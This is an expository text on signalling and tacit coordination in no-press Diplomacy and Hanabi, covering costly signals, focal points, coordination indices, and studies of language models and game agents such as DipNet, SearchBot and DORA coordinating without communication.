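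Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four kinds of cost by when the sender incurs them and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Diplomacy has examples of each.

| | The sender pays regardless | The cost depends on follow-through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | **Sunk:** France spends two armies' turns on a bounce in Burgundy | **Reducible:** Austria spends a turn moving an army next to Munich, which pays off only if it attacks |
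| Paid later | **Instalment:** Austria commits a unit to bouncing in Galicia every turn | **Tied hands:** Italy leaves Venice exposed to Austria, and will lose it if it breaks the peace |

In Quek's experiments, high costs of every kind made a signal more credible. Low costs generally did no better than no cost, except when the sender could recover them by following through. A player who can bear only a low cost may therefore do best to choose one they can recover only by keeping their word.

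People sometimes also trust others more for making an effort, even when that effort seems to be weak evidence of trustworthiness. McEllin (2022) found that people trusted a partner more if the partner had put effort into making movements informative, which at least made the joint task easier. But *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) found that people were more likely to trust promises that took more effort to send, although the senders were not significantly more trustworthy.

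### Impossible orders

A convoy to Switzerland can't succeed, and whether a player can order one depends on who or what processes the orders. In games with a human referee, players can usually write any order they like. In Szykman's most extreme example, Russia suggests an attack on England by ordering its army in Warsaw to support an army from Paris to London. Warsaw is nowhere near London, an army in Paris couldn't reach London anyway, and there may not even be an army in Paris.

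The programs that ran games by email in the 1990s accepted support orders only for provinces the supporting unit could reach. But they accepted almost any convoy order, even from a fleet in port for an army travelling between two inland provinces. They rejected convoys for fleets and convoys that ended at sea. A player with one fleet to spare could therefore suggest nearly any move by an army on land.

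These orders look a lot like cheap talk. They don't bind anyone, and a hostile player can write them as easily as a friendly one. A unit with an impossible order stays where it is, as if its player had ordered it to hold. If the player wanted it to hold anyway, they give up nothing by sending the message, and it is cheap talk in the full sense. If the unit had something better to do, the player loses that unit's turn. But losing the turn does little to make the message credible, because Russia's army in Warsaw loses the same turn whether Russia plans to help France against England or attack France while France is busy.

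Players can also send messages this way through idle units. The board's 75 provinces give 75 × 74 = 5,550 combinations of a starting point and a destination. If the referee accepts all of them, a player can use each idle unit to send one of 5,550 possible messages per turn. Such a game is closer to public press with very short messages than to silence.

Paquette and colleagues closed this channel. Their game engine ruled out invalid orders, including in the human games it converted into training data. DipNet also assigned zero probability to any order that wasn't valid on the current board, so it couldn't order a convoy to Switzerland or learn what one meant. It could still learn from supports, bounces and valid convoys, which can also affect the board. Excluding invalid orders is probably better for a study of silent play, because the agents can't use a spare fleet just to send messages.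 But it left DipNet with fewer ways to communicate than the players Szykman was advising.

### What past orders add to the board

DipNet's inputs were the current position and everyone's orders from the last movement phase. For a support order, the input included who owned the supporting unit, who owned the unit it supported, and which power, if any, the supported move was directed against. If a French army supported another French army's attack on a German unit, for example, the input showed that France had attacked Germany. Paquette and colleagues found that one phase of orders was enough to infer the current relationships between the powers. The model would be unable to distinguish a signal that depends on repetition, such as a third bounce in a row, from a single bounce.

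They also tested a version of DipNet that saw only the board, to measure how much the past orders helped. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted human players' orders.

| Orders predicted | With past orders | Board only |
|---|---|---|
| All orders, given the player's actual earlier orders that turn | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| All orders, given only the model's own earlier predictions | 47.5% | 45.6% |
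| Support orders, first unit in the sequence | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Support orders, sixteenth unit in the sequence | 32.2% | 25.9% |

Past orders make little difference to DipNet's accuracy overall, so the position of the pieces must already reveal most of what can be predicted. Past orders matter much more for support orders late in the sequence, where accuracy falls by about a fifth without them. DipNet predicts a player's units one after another, so an error about who is allied with whom might lead to more errors in later predictions. But two other changes to the model, which didn't alter its inputs, also reduced accuracy more for the sixteenth unit than for the first. Some of the drop may therefore come from the length of the sequence rather than the missing orders.

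The comparison shows that past orders contain information, but players may not have intended them as signals. An army that attacked Munich last turn may well attack it again, and a model can learn this even if no one was trying to communicate. Most of the games also allowed messages, so a support order in the data may follow from a written deal.

### Hints about hidden cards

A move in Diplomacy mostly gives evidence of what a player wants or plans to do. In the card game Hanabi, players use their moves to communicate facts that others can't see. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because players share one score and have very limited ways to communicate.

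Two to five players hold cards facing outwards, so each can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Together, the players try to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Play a card.** If it is the next one its colour needs, it joins the stack. Otherwise the group discards it and loses one of its three lives.
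- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand. This uses one of the group's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token.

The group also recovers a token by completing a stack. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the group scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play.

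A hint in Hanabi must be true and uses up a token, so it isn't cheap talk. It also isn't a costly signal in Spence's sense, because the players share a goal and nobody has to prove good intentions. The tokens only make information scarce, so players try to learn more from each hint than its literal content.

*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes a common case. When the 1s of only some colours have been played, a player who learns that their leftmost card is a 2 will usually assume they can play it, although nobody has mentioned its colour.

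Suppose Ann and Ben have played the red 1 and the blue 1, and the other three stacks are empty. Ann tells Ben that his leftmost card is a 2. Ben can't see any other 2s, so it could be any of the ten in the deck, two in each colour. Only the two red ones and the two blue ones are playable, so if Ben takes the hint literally, he has a 40% chance of playing the card successfully.

But Ben can also ask why Ann chose this hint. Suppose he thinks she would give it 90% of the time if the card were playable and only 10% of the time if it weren't, because she would usually have something more useful to do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the card is playable is then

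(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86%.

The increase from 40% to 86% comes entirely from Ben's beliefs about how Ann chooses her hints. If he thought she was equally likely to give the hint whether or not the card was playable, his estimate would stay at 40%. If she actually ignores playability, he will lose a life 60% of the time he trusts such a hint.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much better people play than the literal content of hints would predict. For each card played, they counted the hands that fitted the hints and the visible cards, and calculated the chance of failure. In 425 online games with human players, they predicted that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did. Even when no hint had pointed to the card, 22.3% of plays failed, compared with a predicted 68.5%.

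They also proved that, with a fair shuffle and no outside information, this gap would tend to zero over many games if the partner's choices conveyed nothing beyond their literal content. The game records don't rule out side chats between players, and the site's community publishes its own conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. People failed on 17.6% of their plays when their AI partner chose hints to prompt particular actions, and on 34.4% when it didn't, although the literal risk was similar.

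Giving a hint an extra meaning also prevents players from using it for other purposes. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) considers a convention that a hint about a single card means "playable now". Players who use it can no longer point out a red card just to stop a partner from discarding it, because the partner would play it. The convention is worth having if players would rarely need the hints it rules out. England's convoy to Norway involves the same trade-off. If everyone took such an order as an offer of transport, Germany wouldn't misread it, but England would need another way to suggest an alliance.

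Experienced Hanabi players go further with a tactic called the finesse. In an example based on one from Bard and colleagues, the white stack is at 1 and the red stack is empty. Ann tells Cat that one of Cat's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which isn't playable yet, but Cat will probably take it for the white 2 and play it. Ben plays before Cat and can see that the card is red. Ann's hint would lead Cat into a mistake unless Ben held the red 1, so he infers that he does, probably as his newest card. He plays that card without knowing anything else about it. Cat can then play the red 2, and the group has played two cards using one hint token.

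*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses the finesse to show why players sometimes need to know one another's strategies as well as the state of the game. Ben can work out that he has the red 1 only if he knows how Cat will react to the hint, and Ann can risk the hint only if she knows that Ben knows this.

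## Settling on the same plan without words

If Austria and Italy want to attack Germany together before either has had a turn in which to signal, each has to guess the other's plan. Suppose both take it for granted that Austria will attack and Italy will support, but Austria could attack any of k provinces, all equally valuable. If each chooses one at random, they both choose a particular province with probability 1/k × 1/k. There are k provinces, so the chance of a match is

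k × (1/k)² = 1/k.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that a player who chooses evenly at random among k options will match its partner with probability 1/k, whatever the partner does, and that no other strategy guarantees a higher probability. In Diplomacy, if Italy chooses this way among four targets, it wastes its support three times out of four on average.

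Players choosing among k options can match more than 1/k of the time if they favor the same ones. If both choose option i with probability pᵢ, they match with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ². Two people who each call heads 80% of the time will match 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), compared with 50% for fair coins. But if one calls heads 80% of the time and the other calls tails 80% of the time, they match just 32% of the time, so a strong preference helps only if the partner shares it.

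### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out to everyone. In one of his examples, two people win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails", and most say "heads". Two people who have to meet in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. People asked to name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. In Diplomacy, Berlin, Kiel and Munich are each worth one supply centre, but Berlin might stand out because it is the German capital.

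There are several explanations of why this works. Ballestero and colleagues take three of their terms from a 1994 study by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden. Under primary salience, a player chooses the option that comes to mind first, and it happens to come to the partner's mind too. Under secondary salience, a player chooses what they expect to come to the partner's mind. Cognitive hierarchy theory extends this to more steps, with some players choosing on impulse, others responding to them, others responding to that second group, and so on.

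Under Schelling salience, players look for a rule that picks out a single option and that their partner could also find. If most people's first thought is 7, a player using secondary salience would choose 7, but a player looking for a rule might choose 1 because it is the first number. In team reasoning, a related idea, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will probably do?", and then carries out their part of the answer.

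None of these explanations can rely on the payoffs alone. Swapping the names of heads and tails wouldn't change the payoffs, so they give no reason to prefer heads. Ballestero and colleagues show that the only strategy unaffected by renaming the options is to randomise evenly. Thinking about the partner doesn't help by itself, because I should say heads if I expect you to, and you should if you expect me to, but the same is true of tails. Cognitive hierarchy theory avoids this circularity by assuming that some players choose on impulse. Team reasoning has to assume that both players will find the same rule, since "we both say tails" would give the same payoff as "we both say heads".

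A focal point therefore depends on who is playing. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. If two players rank the options differently by how much they stand out, there may be no focal point. Researchers have to measure whether AI agents share focal points with people or with one another.

### The coordination index

The usual measure is the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

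CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1).

The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options, k:

NCI = k × CI.

Suppose ten players each choose one of five provinces. Six choose Berlin, two choose Munich, one chooses Kiel, one chooses the Ruhr and nobody chooses Denmark. Then CI = (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36, and NCI = 5 × 0.36, or about 1.78. Random choice gives an average NCI of 1, so these players matched about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. If all ten had chosen Berlin, the NCI would have been 5.

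### Language models on questions written for people

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham for a 2010 study. Each city had its own 14 questions, each with a short list of possible answers. The three instructions were to "pick" any answer, to "guess" a partner's answer, or to "coordinate", which earned both partners a reward if their answers matched. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders, and were told that the partner was another language model.

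The table shows the average normalised index for people and for two of the model families, with no extra advice in the prompt.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
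| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed only slightly more than chance when they were free to pick, and much more when they had a reason to match. In Amsterdam, most of the increase came with the instruction to coordinate, which fits team reasoning better than secondary salience (guessing what the partner will pick). In Nottingham, most of it came with the instruction to guess, which fits secondary salience. The models already agreed often when free to pick, and telling them to coordinate added little. From "pick" to "coordinate", people's score on the Nottingham questions rose by 0.98, compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen.

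When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The researchers write that people also do better on the Nottingham questions when each family is scored separately, but the averages in the table don't clearly support this.

The biggest failures in Nottingham were on questions that people found easy:

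- **Five times of the week.** People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers.
- **Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada or Ontario.** People mostly chose Florida. The models tended to take whatever came first in the list, which doesn't help if the partner sees another order.
- **Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy.** People chose money and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71 and chose chocolate most often.

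On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list, while people tended to choose 2000.

Aharon and colleagues ran two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The higher levels brought no clear improvement and sometimes lowered the score. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option anyway. This is less surprising if focal points work because they are obvious, since a player who keeps thinking will find more reasons to choose other options, and the partner may not find the same reasons.

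A prompt about human culture helped much more. It told the model that it was in Nottingham or Amsterdam and, when the task was to match a partner's choice, that the partner was a person from the same place. The pooled models then equalled or beat people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, their score rose to 4.74 out of 5 because they nearly always chose Saturday night. The prompt didn't help on the question that had Florida as an option. The models did better on that question when a prompt told them to choose the option most unlike the others, and almost all of them chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They could then match each other but would rarely have matched the people who chose Florida.

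A high index within a group of models therefore doesn't mean they can coordinate with people. Aharon and colleagues also measured agreement in a mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B. Under "coordinate", the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone on the Nottingham questions and 0.54 lower on the Amsterdam ones. The culture prompt narrowed these gaps to 0.49 and 0.09.

### Dividing things up on the Bargaining Table

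In these questions both partners want the same thing, whereas in the support game each would rather attack. Aharon and colleagues also used the Bargaining Table, a game where the players' interests partly conflict. The blue and orange players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board, with several disks of different values around them. Each player secretly assigns every disk to one of the two squares. If they agree about a disk, the player whose square they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value, so each loses 0.6 on a disputed disk worth 3.

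With k disks there are 2ᵏ equilibria, one for each way of dividing the disks without a dispute. Given the board's layout, an obvious choice is to give each disk to the nearest player. The table shows what blue and a human partner earned across the games, based on choices that Mizrahi and colleagues recorded from students.

| Who played blue | Blue's total | Partner's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
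| People | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| A program that follows the nearest-player rule | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| A program that claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-oss-120B played much like the nearest-player program, and both sides earned more than when a person played blue. Again, more reasoning didn't help, but a larger model did. Partners of GPT-oss-20B earned 18.8 on average, compared with 32.0 for partners of GPT-oss-120B, while the two models earned about the same themselves.

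The program that claimed everything still earned more for itself than any other blue player, because many people gave way rather than dispute a disk. But two such programs playing each other would have lost 41.6 between them. A focal point can show players how to divide things up, but it doesn't remove the temptation to demand more from a partner who will probably yield.

### Copies of the same model

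In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues gave each of 13 models a more favourable partner, an independent copy of itself. Each model knew it was playing a copy. The copies could not exchange messages, shared no memory and played only one round. Each saw the payoff table and gave a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected joint payoff.

They scored it on a scale from −1, the worst possible joint result, to 1, the best, with 0 set at the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike. In the support game, attacks would score −1 if they always failed, 0 if they succeeded 48% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, and 1 if they always succeeded.

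Language models often favour the first option in a list, so Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels. With labels A, B and C, the action called A in one version becomes B in the next and C in the one after. The researchers translated each answer back to the original action before scoring it. A model that always answers "A" therefore picks each action equally often across the rotations, so its bias can't be mistaken for finding the best action.

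The two commercial models did well. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of the seven types of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game (in which a contributor gives something up to benefit both players) and the battle of the sexes (which has the same structure as the support game). The 11 open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, varied much more. Some scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game, but several scored below −0.5 when the two copies had to choose different actions, and one scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes. Scores were nearly the same in games with two actions as in games with ten, and larger open models weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

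The open models also played in two teams of two or three agents. Some beat the equilibrium in several types of game when they had two actions to choose from, but nearly all fell below it when they had three. The commercial models didn't play these games because of the cost, so we can infer little from these results about stronger models.

Rotating the labels doesn't rule out every effect of list order, because if both copies see the same rotated list, they can still match by taking the first option. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested how much this matters by showing two copies of a model the same eight targets in different orders. The copies could take a target only if both chose it on the same step, and they had ten steps to take all eight. They finished 96.7% of the time with a shared order and a simple prompt, but never when one copy saw the list reversed.

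### Choosing the same thing or different things

Similarity helps players when they need to make the same choice and hurts them when they need to make different ones. If two copies of an agent choose independently from k options with the same probabilities, they can match every time by putting all the probability on one option. But the probability that they differ is at most 1 − 1/k, which they reach by choosing each option with equal probability.

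Yuan and colleagues also ran a version in which the two copies had to choose different targets. With eight targets left, copies with the same probabilities will differ at most 7/8 of the time. To take all eight in four steps, the minimum, they have to differ on every step, and the chance of this is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

With ten steps and the simple prompt, the two copies finished 40.7% of the time, even though the prompt labeled one "Leader" and the other "Follower".

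Asking each copy to predict the other's choice raised the success rate only to 72.7% when the copies had to choose different targets, and lowered it from 96.7% to 86.7% when they had to choose the same one. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both needed the same target, but only about 30% when they needed different ones. A copy that expects its partner to choose Berlin might switch to Munich, but the partner may have made the same prediction and switched too.

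Players can avoid this problem if something distinguishes them and both know how to use it. Austria and Italy can each choose between two joint plans, "Austria attacks" and "Italy attacks", instead of between "attack" and "support". A focal point can then help them choose the same plan. For example, alphabetical order would make Austria the attacker, and so might Italy's army having nothing else to do.

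Yuan and colleagues prompted each copy, roughly, to decide whether a target needs one agent or both, put the targets in an order anyone could work out, and take the share matching its own label. With this prompt, the copies succeeded at least 99% of the time in both versions. The labels were essential. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, copies with identical descriptions finished only 0.7% of the time when they had to differ, compared with 92.7% for copies called "A0" and "A1" and 100% for "Leader" and "Follower". Because the prompt supplied much of the agreement in advance, the experiment shows that copies can follow a shared method but provides much less evidence about whether they would invent one.

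GPT-5.6 Luna may have used labels without any such help. It scored at least 0.86 in Sinishaw and colleagues' game of choosing different actions, a score two copies couldn't have reached if both chose with the same probabilities. One copy was Player 1 and the other Player 2, so each could, for instance, have taken the action matching its number.

### Coordinating or merely alike

Two copies of a model might make the same choice because they have the same habits, rather than because they are coordinating. In games that reward matching choices, Sinishaw and colleagues' scores can't distinguish the two, because such copies would beat the equilibrium without considering each other at all. Researchers also need to know how often the copies agree when they have no reason to.

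Ballestero and colleagues measured this with 301 people and 16 models in November 2025. They asked 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants could give any valid answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Partners | Any answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
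|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The copies match mostly because they are alike. They agreed 58% of the time without trying to, and trying added 14 percentage points, slightly less than the 17 it added for people. The true effect of trying may be larger, because the models were told to think thoroughly when they had to match or differ, but not when they chose freely. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the free choice, agreement between copies fell to 45%.

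The answers show that the models did more than repeat their usual answers. When they could name any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% when they had to match. The letter "e" was their fifth most common free choice, but it made up half of their answers when they had to match, perhaps because it is the most common letter in English. These look like cases of Schelling salience, in which a player gives up their first thought for an answer that their partner can work out.

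Models differed a lot. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time when free to choose, 85% when told to match and 12% when told to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed about 92% of the time whatever the instruction, so their high score for matching isn't evidence of coordination. One Claude 4 model agreed less when it was told to match (79%) than when it wasn't (89%).

The copies had trouble differing even though they had enough answers to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points in the right direction in each task.

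### Partners with different ideas of what is natural

Pairs of different models matched 52% of the time when they were trying to, less often than copies of the same model (72%) but more often than people. They were much better than copies at choosing different options. Random differences between their habits help when they need to choose differently, but cause trouble when they need to match and each model strongly favors a different option.

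Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, observed this in a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees them a net gain of 5. She can also signal for free by turning a light on or off, but they have never agreed what the light means. If Bob guesses based on the light and is right with probability p, they gain 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 75%.

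Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean the cat and did well when paired with a copy of itself. In one game it played Alice with GPT-5.2 as Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no real reason to prefer either meaning, but used the light anyway. GPT-5.2 took "light on" to mean the dog, which it called the natural convention, and they lost 10 points. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always gave up points for the safe option. After Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was a copy, they chose it only about half the time when the animal was a dog. GPT-5.2 went from choosing it about 75% of the time to about 5%, and began to turn the light on whatever the animal was, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

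Newer models don't show a clear improvement. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid for the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

More than one option can stand out, too. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and a different lever had a big red arrow beside it. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play it. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either cue would have worked if all the players had followed it.

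Different models can coordinate well if they share a method. When Yuan and colleagues used their prompt with two different models, the pairs succeeded at least 96% of the time in every version of the game. Hayler and colleagues tried a more cautious prompt, which told models to avoid any signal whose meaning they could just as well reverse. In the game with the cat and the dog, different models then consistently took the safe option worth 5 points. But in games where the players had time to establish a signal's meaning during play, the same prompt made them keep choosing the safe option and never establish one.

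## Conventions that agents learn, and why strangers cannot follow them

In the game with the cat and the dog, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost points because they interpreted the light differently. An agent that learns Diplomacy by playing against copies of itself can have the same trouble whenever two units must work together. Its copies share its habits, so training never shows it that another player might have different ones. The early learning agents mostly avoided this problem because they started by imitating people.

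### Improving on imitation

DipNet could imitate human players, but Paquette and colleagues gained little by training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, found a method that worked. They started with a network that imitated people and repeated three steps:

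1. On each turn of a practice game, sample two guesses about what the other six powers will order.
2. Sample 16 possible sets of orders for the player, and choose the one with the best predicted result against those guesses.
3. Train the network to predict the chosen orders and the results of the games, then start again.

A best response to one strategy can do terribly against another, so the strongest version responded to a mixture of all the earlier networks. One copy of this version scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of it.

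Anthony and colleagues also varied where the possible orders in step 2 came from. The table shows one agent's average scores against six opponents.

| Source of possible orders | Against six DipNets | Against six agents trained with these methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation only | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Half imitation, half latest network | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Latest network only | 13.7% | 14.4% |

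Agents that chose only from their own networks' suggestions did fairly well against other trained agents, but scored below the 14.3% baseline against DipNet. One DipNet scored only 1.6% against six of them, so they weren't weaker than DipNet. They had probably drifted from the habits that DipNet copied from people.

### SearchBot and regret matching

SearchBot also starts from a model of human play. Gray and colleagues trained the model on 46,148 games from the site webDiplomacy, using only the orders of players with above-average ratings. The model's input included whether each game allowed messages, so it could learn how people play differently without them.

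SearchBot's short list usually has five sets of orders per unit, so a power with three units gets 15. The rounds of calculation that follow use an algorithm called regret matching. A player's regret for an option is how much better they would have done so far by always choosing it. In each round, every player draws an option at random, and then updates the regret R(a) for each option a:

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v̄

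Here v(a) is what a would have earned against the options the others drew, and v̄ is the average payoff of the player's current strategy against them. In the next round, the player chooses each option in proportion to its regret, ignoring negative regrets:

p(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ max(0, R(b)), summed over all options b.

If no regret is positive, the player chooses evenly.

In the support game, Austria and Italy both start with zero regret and attack half the time. If both attack in the first round, Austria earns 0. It would have earned 2 by supporting, and its strategy earns 1 on average. Its regret is now 0 − 1 = −1 for attacking and 2 − 1 = 1 for supporting, so it will support in the next round. Italy makes the same calculation. The table shows one way the calculation could continue.

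| Round | Chance that Austria attacks | Chance that Italy attacks | Options drawn | Austria's new regrets (attack, support) | Italy's new regrets (attack, support) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Both attack | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | Both support | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | Austria attacks, Italy supports | 3, −1 | 1.33, 2.33 |
| 4 | 100% | 36% | | | |

The two players are now heading for the equilibrium in which Austria attacks. If they had drawn the opposite roles in round 3, they would be heading for the other one. Regret matching can therefore find a workable plan even when there is no good reason to prefer that plan, and two agents calculating separately might find different plans.

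Gray and colleagues checked whether this happened in Diplomacy. They averaged the strategies from separate runs of the search and found that the average was about as close to equilibrium as the individual strategies. The runs must therefore have reached compatible plans most of the time. All the runs used the same model of human play to predict payoffs, and that model probably rarely rated two plans as exactly equal.

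Regret matching guarantees a Nash equilibrium only in special cases, such as two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With seven players, it guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which no player could have done better over all the rounds by sticking to one option. Despite this weaker guarantee, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, almost twice the human average of 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the agent during the three months of testing, so these results don't describe a single version.

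Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of an agent. Over 35 games against each agent, the experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's human model without the search, and 5.7% against SearchBot. All their points against SearchBot came from games as France.

### What a one-turn search can see in a signal

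SearchBot searches only over the current turn's orders. To estimate a payoff, it carries out one combination of orders and then uses the human model to play all seven powers for another two or three turns. A second part of the model predicts the final scores from there. The human model's input includes the latest orders, so the estimated payoff can reflect the benefit of a signal if people usually react to it.

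Suppose Italy has a spare army in Venice, which can either hold or support Austria's fleet in Trieste. The human model predicts that Austria will attack Italy next turn 40% of the time after a hold, but only 25% of the time after a support. If an attack would cost Italy 5 percentage points of its expected score, the support is worth

(0.40 − 0.25) × 5 = 0.75 points.

SearchBot would then prefer the support to the hold, even if Austria's fleet moved and the support had no direct effect.

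But SearchBot can't plan what to do after the signal. Suppose peace with Austria would let Italy send its armies west and gain another 4 points, but human players in Italy's position go west only 30% of the time. The search adds 0.15 × 0.30 × 4 = 0.18 points for this possibility. If Italy were determined to go west, it would gain 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 points. The search undervalues the signal because it models Italy as an ordinary human player from the next turn on.

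The agent also can't invent a signal, because an order has no value as a message unless the human model reacts to it, even if a clever partner would understand it. Like DipNet, the model can't recognise a signal that depends on repetition over several turns. Unusual orders may not even make the short list.

Gray and colleagues published one run of their search for the opening turn, and it shows how an apparent signal can mislead. Italy's likeliest orders, with a probability of 42%, had an army support the fleet in Trieste, which is the traditional offer of peace. But the search gave a combined probability of 36% to orders that sent the same army to attack Trieste. Austria's fleet left for Albania more than 99% of the time, so the support would hardly ever have had a direct effect. An Austrian player who saw the support order might have concluded that Italy wanted peace, when another random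 draw could easily have produced an attack.

### DORA learns without people

SearchBot's habits came from human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA by self-play alone, using the same regret matching as SearchBot on every turn.

An agent that starts from random play may never consider a good set of orders. DORA therefore varies promising sets by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time. If one of about 1,000 variations does better than the current plan, DORA adds it to the list of candidates and recalculates. This helps because useful combinations are rare. In one position from a game against a person, only two of more than four million valid sets of orders could dislodge DORA's army and destroy it.

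DORA did very well in two-player Diplomacy (France against Austria), where there are no allies, averaging 87% over 26 games against five of the variant's top players. In the seven-player game, it did well only among copies of itself. The table includes a related agent that started from networks trained on human games and kept taking its possible orders from the human model during training.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
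|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% |
| Agent with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Agent with a human start | 0.5% |
| Agent with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent with a human start | 2.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute these results to how support works. An order and its support must match exactly, so each workable choice of attacker and target can be an equilibrium, as in the support game. One group of DORAs might learn that Austria attacks Munich with Italy's support, while another learns the reverse. Either convention works within its group, but a player who moves between groups will keep giving the wrong orders.

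Mismatched conventions are especially harmful to the outsider in the one-versus-six test. Seven players form 21 pairs, and 15 of these don't include the outsider. If the outsider's convention never fits, those 15 pairs can still cooperate but the other six can't, which leaves each insider with five possible allies and the outsider with none.

### Could something else explain the scores?

A difference in skill does not seem to explain both results between DORA and SearchBot. If DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots because it was the weaker player, one SearchBot should have done well against six DORAs, but it scored only 1.1%. The two DORA runs are a cleaner test because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. If one had been much stronger, it should have scored above 14.3% against the other, but both scored well below that.

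DORA's network also had a newer design than SearchBot's. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained SearchBot with the newer design, and it still scored only about 0.5% against six DORAs.

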